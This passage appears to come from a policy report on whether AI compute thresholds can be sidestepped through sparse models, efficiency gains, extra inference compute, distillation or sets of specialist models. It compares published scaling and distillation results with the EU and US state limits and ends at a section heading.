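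A small model trained on a lot of text is not necessarily a sign of evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos note that most models already depart from the compute-optimal balance between model size and training data for engineering or economic reasons.

Sparse models complicate both kinds of rule because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and training compute depends mainly on this active count rather than the total. A hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. A dense model with 600 billion parameters would take 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the same data. The sparse model would be below the EU's threshold and the dense one well above it.

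A rule that counted total parameters would cover both, so here a parameter rule could catch a model that a compute rule misses. If the rule counted active parameters, developers could easily stay under it by making their models sparser. The Chinchilla constants come from dense models, so they do not predict how the sparse model would compare with the dense one.

### Why a small change in loss can matter

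A 1.7% rise in loss is misleadingly small because most of the total is E, which no model can remove. The reducible part, where models differ, rises by half.

Small differences also accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, while a model that is right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time. Loss does not translate directly into reliability per step, but a modest difference in prediction could similarly become a large difference in what a model can do.

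Judging by OpenAI's own figures, modest reductions in loss can accompany large gains in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in predicting text is central to understanding advances in AI, because most other methods harness abilities that come from predicting text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures he released. On the company's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a reduction of 8%. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

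Those numbers cannot be compared with the ones in the table, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and different text gives different values. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This matters for the harm test because a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know how well a model can carry them out, not how well it performs on average.

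Training after the main run adds to the difficulty. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in use. The formula supports the view that cutting compute tenfold makes a model meaningfully weaker, but it cannot show whether the weaker model would fail the tasks a regulator cares about.

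### How quickly better methods catch up

The Chinchilla constants reflect the methods and data of about 2022. A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP can do better than the formula predicts by using better training data, model design or training procedures. Such improvements make compute thresholds outdated over time.

Researchers usually express this progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, made a widely used estimate based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model of how prediction improved with model size, training data and time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that matching a given level of performance took half as much compute after every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5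 to 14.3. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later authors generally round to 3.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from different evidence. It tracked the falling price of using open models at a given level of performance, then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of around 3× a year. This estimate is for the cost of running models, which is related to but different from the cost of training them.

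Most of the higher estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on a common capability scale. Its main method gave 6× a year, and a simpler regression gave 20×. Directly comparing older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute gave about 10×, with individual cases ranging from 2× to 400×. Ho reports these results in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review from Epoch AI.

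The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's capability index. For each level of the index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through those points. A weighted average of the slopes gave about 60× a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The median slope was 16× a year, and Scher prefers it because extreme cases affect it less.

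Trend lines based on only a few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million times in a year. More likely, the two companies had different methods at the same time, or one of them used its compute less well. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Scher acknowledged that the analysis leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates, but expected this to make the result too low.

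Statistical models have a similar weakness. Ho's 2025 estimate was based on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result substantially in either direction. Whitfill and two colleagues estimated the rate at 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the later ones include some of the gains from post-training. Some newer models also learned from the outputs of larger ones, and leaving out the larger model's compute makes the smaller model look more efficient than it would be alone. Epoch AI's overall best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

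If the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of r each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match a 10^26 FLOP model from ln(10)/ln(r) years earlier. The table applies this formula to several estimates of r.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Time for 10^25 FLOP to match an earlier 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 2.1 years |
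| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a new 10^25 model can match a 10^26 model trained little more than two years earlier, which is about as long as a legislature might take to revise a threshold. But a developer with ten times more compute can usually adopt the same improvements, so the gap between models of the same date need not close and may even widen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer that keeps up with that growth and also makes its methods three times more efficient each year gains the equivalent of 15 times more compute annually, while one that stays at 10^25 gains only the factor of three.

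### Where the gains come from

Experimental evidence suggests smaller efficiency gains than the highest estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under 2× a year.

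This test covered public methods at a millionth of the EU's threshold, so it may miss companies' private improvements and gains that appear only in large models. Its finding about data still matters for regulation, because a developer can improve its data without changing the model size or the amount of training, and neither a parameter count nor a compute total would reveal the improvement.

Other experiments suggest that much of the progress depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained models with older and newer designs and measured how the newer designs' advantage changed with compute. It estimated a gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade at the largest scales, while Ho's 2024 estimate implies 22,000-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the gain came from the change to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current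 language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute.

If progress mostly helps large training runs, developers below a threshold benefit less from it than the headline rates imply. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the main result required extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. The EU and California thresholds (10^25 and 10^26 FLOP) are higher still. The difference between the two thresholds may therefore be much smaller than the difference between a laboratory experiment and a commercial model.

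A threshold could also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because companies were enlarging their runs. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might find more methods suited to small runs. Current AI laws impose extra duties rather than a limit, so the incentive to find such methods is weaker. Even so, past progress at small scale might underestimate what companies would achieve with a strong reason to try.

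Progress may have sped up since researchers made most of these estimates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's data that its models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. The loss figures alone don't show how much of this came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. The online commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that this was a one-time jump rather than a lasting acceleration, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

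### Using more compute after training

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by having the model reason for longer or make more attempts at each answer. The computation a model uses to answer users does not count towards the EU, California or New York thresholds.

Pistillo and Villalobos measure the trade-off between training and inference compute relative to the compute per answer of a model trained with the best split between parameters and data. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can generally replace about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, performance usually stops improving. But in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

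These fields are probably an exception because their answers are easier to check. If a program can test each attempt, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is useful, because the program can discard the failures. With a business plan or a piece of medical advice, someone has to recognise the best answer, so generating more of them helps less. Pistillo and Villalobos draw partly on experiments with easily checked answers. On one coding benchmark, making 1,000 times as many attempts helped more than using 100 times as much training compute. In another test, making ten times as many attempts helped only as much as using five times the training compute.

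Staying below a threshold this way is expensive for a large service. If the exchange is proportional, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute would take roughly 10 to 30 times more compute per answer. The 10^25 model in the first table normally uses about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the 10^26 model about 2 × 10^12. The smaller model would therefore need between 6.2 × 10^12 and 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP per token of finished output, several times more than the larger one.

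The smaller training run saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP. At those rates, the developer would use up that saving after producing 5 trillion to 21 trillion tokens. With 100 million users each receiving 1,000 tokens a day, that would take about two to seven months. After that, staying under the threshold would use more compute than it had saved. The model's answers would also be slower. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise expect the extra compute to make this route less attractive than it first appears.

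Someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a person planning a cyberattack, might pay for 1,000 attempts at one problem and stay far below those totals. The extra cost therefore helps deter a company from using this route for a mass-market product, but protects much less against misuse of a model that is already available. Still, *The Closing Window* notes that if dangerous results take enough inference compute, they may be possible only on large clusters of chips, which governments could monitor.

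Models also have to learn to use the extra computation well. Companies use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length, and the compute used for this training does count towards the EU, California and New York thresholds. The training can take little compute relative to its benefit. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute budget for the reasoning model R1 on post-training. In its review, Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in compute efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

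It is less clear whether such gains extend to other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around when companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. However, one index showed no acceleration. It was based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that rising spending on inference does not explain most of the recent gains. If that is right, better training matters more than extra compute per answer, and a developer below a threshold could keep much of the benefit without the higher running costs.

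## What distillation experiments show

The scaling laws above describe models that learn from ordinary text. They are harder to apply to distillation, because the student also benefits from the computation already used to train the teacher. Experiments give some idea of how much ability a student can gain this way and how much computation it takes.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, the only target is the token that came next in the text. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the student model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69, however it divides the remaining 0.5 among wrong answers.

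In the classic form of distillation, the teacher reads the same text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give 0.80 to Canberra, 0.15 to Sydney and 0.05 to Melbourne. These probabilities become the target, and the student's loss is

loss = −[p₁ ln(q₁) + p₂ ln(q₂) + p₃ ln(q₃) + …]

where each p is the teacher's probability for a token and each q is the student's. If the student gives the three cities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its loss is 0.82. The lowest possible value is 0.61, which the student reaches only by matching the teacher exactly. Training then lowers this loss in the usual way.

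A single sentence now also shows that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Melbourne. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who proposed this form of distillation in 2015, thought the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers helped explain why it works. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), researchers still do not agree on the explanation.

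This method needs the teacher's full probabilities and usually needs both models to divide text into the same tokens. A company that owns the teacher can meet both requirements, and so can anyone using a suitable open-weight model. Outsiders who pay for access to a commercial model usually get only its text. *SODA* (2026) describes text-only distillation as the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

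To distil from text, a developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the responses, and trains the student to predict each response token by token. The training loss is the usual one, but the text comes from the teacher instead of from humans. In the example, the student would see "Canberra" in about four responses out of five and a wrong city in the rest, so it would need many responses to learn what it could learn at once from the teacher's probabilities. Generated text also mixes the teacher's decisions with its style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) finds that this makes it harder for small students to learn to operate websites, because they have to learn both.

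### Early successes and a warning

*KDFP* (2026) traces distillation to a 2006 paper by Bucilua and colleagues, who used large models to generate training data for smaller ones. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT, was an early success with language models. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and that training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT itself.

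MiniLLM is a distillation method from 2023 whose developers trained similar models with and without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plotted the results against training compute and found that the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. Their own estimate for distillation and related techniques is higher, up to about ten times, based partly on students about ten times smaller than their teachers. But a smaller student saves that much only if it is as capable as its teacher, and some of these students were not. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

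Early results from text-only distillation were less promising. In 2023, many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

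On standard tests of knowledge and programming, however, the models trained on broad collections of ChatGPT conversations did no better than before that training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data.

Narrow imitation worked far better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one test of factual knowledge, and a model trained on them scored close to ChatGPT on that test. This suggests that the broad imitation failed largely because the data covered too little. The researchers thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied data set. The 2023 result still shows the risk of judging student models by their style, but it is weak evidence of what distillation can achieve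 now, because developers have since built much larger data sets.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge's team at Apple systematically studied distillation during pre-training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and the students learned from the teachers' full output probabilities. The team used the results to fit a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time could be as useful as a larger one.

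If a teacher model already existed, a distilled student could reach a lower loss than an ordinarily trained model of the same size and compute. Ordinary training caught up beyond a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. If a developer had to train a teacher to make just one student, and counted the compute used to train it, ordinary training was always better.

Distillation lets a developer produce a single model of a given size and quality with less compute only if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or training more students, or if nobody counts the teacher's training. The EU's guidelines exclude that training and the state laws do not mention it, so the compute that legally counts toward a distilled model can be much lower than the compute used to produce it.

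The formula also suggests that a developer that used a full 10^25 FLOP on a very small student would probably gain little from having a teacher, because ordinary training would work about as well with that much compute. Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. This effect is known as the capacity gap.

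These experiments were small compared with commercial training. Even training the largest model on the largest data set would have taken only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the EU's threshold. The experiments also measured only loss after pre-training, not what a finished model can do.

### One student, counted three ways

The compute behind a distilled model has three parts: training the student, running the teacher, and training the teacher. If the teacher writes text for the student, the usual approximations give

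total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_G + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on, and D_G is the number of tokens the teacher generates.

Suppose the teacher is the 10^26 FLOP model from the scaling-law table, with 1.02 trillion parameters. The student has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the teacher generated. The developer uses all of the teacher's output.

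| What the total includes | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | EU threshold (10^25) | California and New York threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Plus the teacher's generation of data | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

All three rows describe the same model, but which thresholds it crosses depends on the counting method. The EU's method matches the second row if the generated data is private.

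Generating training data with another model can take a lot of compute. Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data would have added another 2.1 × 10^23. Phi-4 is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with or without this addition, but adding the same proportion would put any model trained with more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold.

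The ratio of the compute used to generate text to the compute used to train the student is 1/3 × N_T/N_S × D_G/D_S, where N_T and N_S are the parameter counts of the teacher and student, D_G is the number of tokens generated, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. In the example this is 1/3 × 10.2 × 1/15, or about 23%. Developers can reduce the ratio by training on the same generated text several times. Microsoft trained phi-4 on most of its synthetic data almost 14 times.

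Using full probabilities can take much more compute. If the teacher in the example supplied them for all 15 trillion tokens, running it would take about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student. A developer could store the probabilities and use them for several students, but a regulator would then have to decide how to divide the compute used to produce them among those students.

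The same question applies to the teacher's training compute. If its 10^26 FLOP were divided equally among ten students, each would be assigned 10^25 FLOP, bringing its total to about 2.1 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold but far below California's. If the full 10^26 FLOP were counted for each student, all ten would exceed both thresholds.

Even the most complete count of training compute could miss some of the computation behind a model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data at that stage, but its model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's. Nobody could realistically work out how much of OpenAI's compute to count toward DeepSeek's model.

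### Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce 800,000 training samples. They then fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on these samples alone, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems that several of the models solved on the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

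| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead of a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
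| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The larger students kept most of R1's ability, but none matched it on any of the four tests. The smallest student was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics but much worse at science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student clearly beat a model of the same size that was trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher.

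The distillation itself took very little compute. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, R1 would have needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to generate them, since it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would have taken another 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Together, these are about 1/5,000 of the EU's threshold. This kind of distillation would therefore rarely push a finished model over a threshold it was below, even if regulators counted the data generation and all of the student's training.

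However, R1 was not above the EU's threshold either. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With post-training at the 20% share mentioned earlier, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The experiment shows that reasoning ability can be transferred between models with little compute, but it does not show that a student below a threshold can acquire the abilities of a teacher above it.

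### Newer tests at equal compute

Guo's team compared how well the models performed but not how much compute each method needed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared compute in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. They studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The student learns which of its choices the teacher would have made differently, whereas in basic reinforcement learning it learns only whether its final answer was right.

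The detailed feedback takes a lot of compute. For each token the student writes, reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per student parameter, and distillation adds two per teacher parameter. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation takes 2.6 times as much compute per token as reinforcement learning.

Distillation from a separate, already trained teacher usually did worse than reinforcement learning. On one programming test, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% with reinforcement learning after about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it never got above 28.7%, even though that run used more than 100 times as much compute. Reinforcement learning also did better on mathematics problems that the student almost never solved and the teacher usually did, where a teacher should help most. Distillation did better when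 the student wrote a single answer per problem, but only in mathematics.

This is compatible with the DeepSeek result because the training methods differed. R1's students were trained on finished solutions from a much larger teacher, while the students in the newer tests generated their own answers, which often grew until they reached the length limit. The two studies suggest that distillation's benefits depend heavily on the teacher and the method, so no single discount factor would suit every distilled model.

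The result changed when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the original student could then match its teacher using one-fiftieth of the compute that the reinforcement learning had needed. But the developer must train the teacher first, and that teacher is already the model the developer wanted. If the count includes the teacher's training, distillation increases the total compute.

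Liu and colleagues combined two teachers, one for mathematics and one for programming, into a single student. Even counting the compute used to train both teachers, this took 42% less compute than using reinforcement learning to teach one model both subjects. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the tenfold difference between the EU and California thresholds.

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The 14-billion-parameter student's score rose steadily with larger teachers, from 77.7% to 87.3%. The smallest student did best with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, scoring 40.8%, and fell to 37.7% with the largest teacher. This is another example of the capacity gap, which limits how far a developer can shrink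 a model by giving it a better teacher.

Bao's team also found that students always outperformed smaller teachers. A developer could therefore do the reinforcement learning on a small model and pass the results to a larger one, which would reduce the larger model's training compute. But the larger model would still need its own pre-training, and the larger student in the experiments did better with a teacher of its own size.

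### What transfers, and whether students match their teachers

Reasoning in mathematics, science and programming transfers well, as the R1 students show. These fields have many problems with checkable answers, so developers can discard a teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them. Style also transfers easily, as do narrow skills that the training data covers thoroughly.

Factual knowledge transfers less well. Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and on a mathematics test (80.4% to 74.6%). But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o 39.4%. Some of that gap may come from phi-4's post-training, which aimed to reduce invented answers, because SimpleQA gives no credit for declining to answer.

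The same team avoided that problem in a separate experiment. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data and compared it, before any post-training, with an earlier phi model. The new model did as well or better on seven of eight tests but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. A small model can store only a limited number of facts, and synthetic data may not contain many of them. Giving the model web search could make up for some of this loss.

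Training on a stronger teacher's output can also make a student model less versatile. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned chemistry from a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model gained 6.5 points on the kind of task it had trained on but lost about 4 and 5 points on two other sets of chemistry tasks.

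Phi-4 is the best example here of a small student model outperforming its larger teacher, GPT-4o, though only on some tests. It also did well on mathematics competitions held after its developers had collected their training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But besides GPT-4o's output, its developers used web pages, books, code and tens of millions of questions written by people, and they checked many of the generated answers by running code or taking a majority vote. Its success is therefore evidence for the value of good training data in general, as well as for distillation.

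Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a student with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5-Chat after learning only from its text. They trained a second model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that resembled the teacher's. On everyday chat prompts, GPT-4o gave the student an average score of 52.1 and GPT-5-Chat 51.7. But the student had scored 50.0 before distillation. The test cannot show that the distilled student is as capable as GPT-5-Chat, because it put even an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model within two points of GPT-5-Chat. It also relies on ratings, which raises a problem similar to the one with the crowd workers in 2023.

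No smaller student in these experiments matched a stronger teacher across a wide range of tasks. The experiments were not designed to test a regulation, and most used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on mathematics, programming or chat. A direct test would compare a distilled model just below a threshold with an ordinary model from the same time well above it. Students trained with about 10^25 FLOP might do better than the small ones in these studies, since larger students gained more from strong teachers. But their teachers would also be larger, and the capacity gap depends on the difference between teacher and student.

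## What experiments with sets of specialised models show

Each distilled model described above had to match a larger model on its own. A developer could instead train a set of specialised models, each below the threshold, and divide the work among them.

### Why compute does not simply add up

Twenty models trained separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but they are not equivalent to one model trained with that amount. In a single run, all the data adjusts the same parameters, so what a model learns from chemistry textbooks can help it answer a question about medicine, whereas separately trained models each learn only from their own data. The developer also spends compute twenty times on teaching grammar, arithmetic and common facts, because every model needs them. By the Chinchilla formula, each model's reducible loss would be about 70% higher than that of one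 model trained with the full amount.

Combining the models' answers does not automatically close this gap. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) spent half a compute budget on one small language model, made eight copies of it, and trained each copy on a random eighth of the data. They blended the copies' predictions and measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 16 means a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens.

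The blended copies trained on random data had a perplexity of 18.9, while a single model trained with the same total compute had 16.3. But when each copy trained on a different kind of text, such as court opinions or scientific papers, the set's perplexity fell to 14.6. Specialisation therefore mattered more than the number of models. Li and colleagues suspect that the copies trained on random data did worse because they often made the same mistakes.

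Separate models can also help when a developer runs short of data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. Averaging their predictions could give a lower loss than one larger model with the same total number of parameters. However, every model then has to run for every answer.

In *The Law of Multi-model Collaboration*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the most that a set of models could gain over a single model. For each text, they took the loss of whichever of 71 open models had predicted it best. As the total parameter count grew, the loss of the best sets approached 1.25, compared with 2.21 for single models. The researchers acknowledge that no working system could choose models this way, because doing so requires already having the text to be predicted. They also counted parameters,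 not training compute. Their result is good evidence that models have different strengths, but a real system could achieve only part of the estimated gain.

### Specialists that share a starting model

Li and colleagues proposed Branch-Train-Merge, which starts with one model trained on varied text. The developer copies it, trains each copy on one field, and combines the copies by blending their predictions or averaging their parameters. In a larger test, 64 such specialists took 2,565 hours of chip time to train and predicted text about as well as a single model that took 6,144. Some of this saving came from chips spending less time exchanging data, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller.

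The specialists worked better when they all started from the same trained model. When they started from random values, averaging their parameters produced a useless model, with a perplexity in the thousands. Blending their predictions still worked, but less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. The best results came from spending about 40% to 60% of the total compute on the starting model.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) added a final stage of joint training. The researchers made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on programming and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the copies and the original into one sparse model, in which a small component called a router chooses which of their parameters process each token. Finally, they trained the combined model on all the data.

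This model averaged 47.9 across the tests. A similar sparse model whose parts had trained together throughout scored 47.3 and used slightly more chip time. Blending the separate specialists' predictions without the joint stage gave only 43.4.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combined specialists without joint training on their data. Each specialist was trained alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so that they all learned to work with that model. With four sets of data, the combined model averaged 47.8. A sparse model trained jointly with the same compute scored 46.3, but it saw only half as much data, because joint training took about twice as much compute per token. With twice the compute and all the data, the jointly trained model reached 51.5.

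Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. They combined a 7-billion-parameter model with specialists in mathematics, programming, tool use and safety, then trained only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything. The retrained model was much better at programming, scoring 59.6 compared with 49.9. The comparison did not hold total compute equal, and the combined model is larger and takes more compute to run.

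The close results in these studies mostly concern the last part of training. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than three-quarters of the total compute for the Branch-Train-MiX model built from it. In the largest FlexOlmo test, the shared model had trained on 4 trillion tokens before the later stages added 150 billion, less than 4% of the total. The experiments show that models can specialise separately late in training with little loss in performance, but they are much weaker evidence that twenty models could train separately from the beginning.

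### Averaging the specialists' parameters

Averaging is the cheapest way to combine specialists, because it needs no further training and leaves a model of the original size. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models and found that the average loss closely followed

L ≈ L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, N is the number of parameters in the starting model, and b is a small correction. L∞ is the loss that would remain however many specialists the developer added, and it falls as the starting model gets larger. A sets how much additional specialists can help.

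If b is zero, five specialists achieve 80% of the maximum reduction possible from adding specialists to the first, and twenty achieve 95%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that most of the benefit came from the first five or six. A developer therefore cannot make up for a small starting model by averaging in more and more specialists.

Their largest starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, has 72 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would put the 72B model's training compute at almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is close to the EU's threshold, but the specialist training added very little compute.

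Results on practical tasks are less encouraging than results on loss. Wang and colleagues found that averaging approached the performance of one model fine-tuned on all the fields. In contrast, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of models for customer support, found that merging several specialists did not match joint fine-tuning, and that adding a fourth specialist did not raise the average score. When Morrison and colleagues averaged specialists after long separate training, the method failed almost completely, with an overall score of 6.5, probably because the specialists had become too different from one another.

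### Sending each query to one model

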